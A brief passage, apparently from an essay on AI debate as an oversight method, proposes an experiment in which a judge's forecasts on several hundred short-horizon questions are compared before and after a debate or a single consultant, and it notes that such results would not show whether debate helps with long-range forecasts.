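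Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing tools. A judge would state a probability for each of several hundred unresolved questions, then state another after reading a debate or talking to a single consultant. A few weeks later, the outcomes would show which procedure had improved the judge's forecasts. The debaters could also be scored then, gaining points for moving the judge's probability toward what happened and losing points for moving it away. But the questions would have to resolve within weeks, so the results would not show whether debate also helps with a forecast about 2040.
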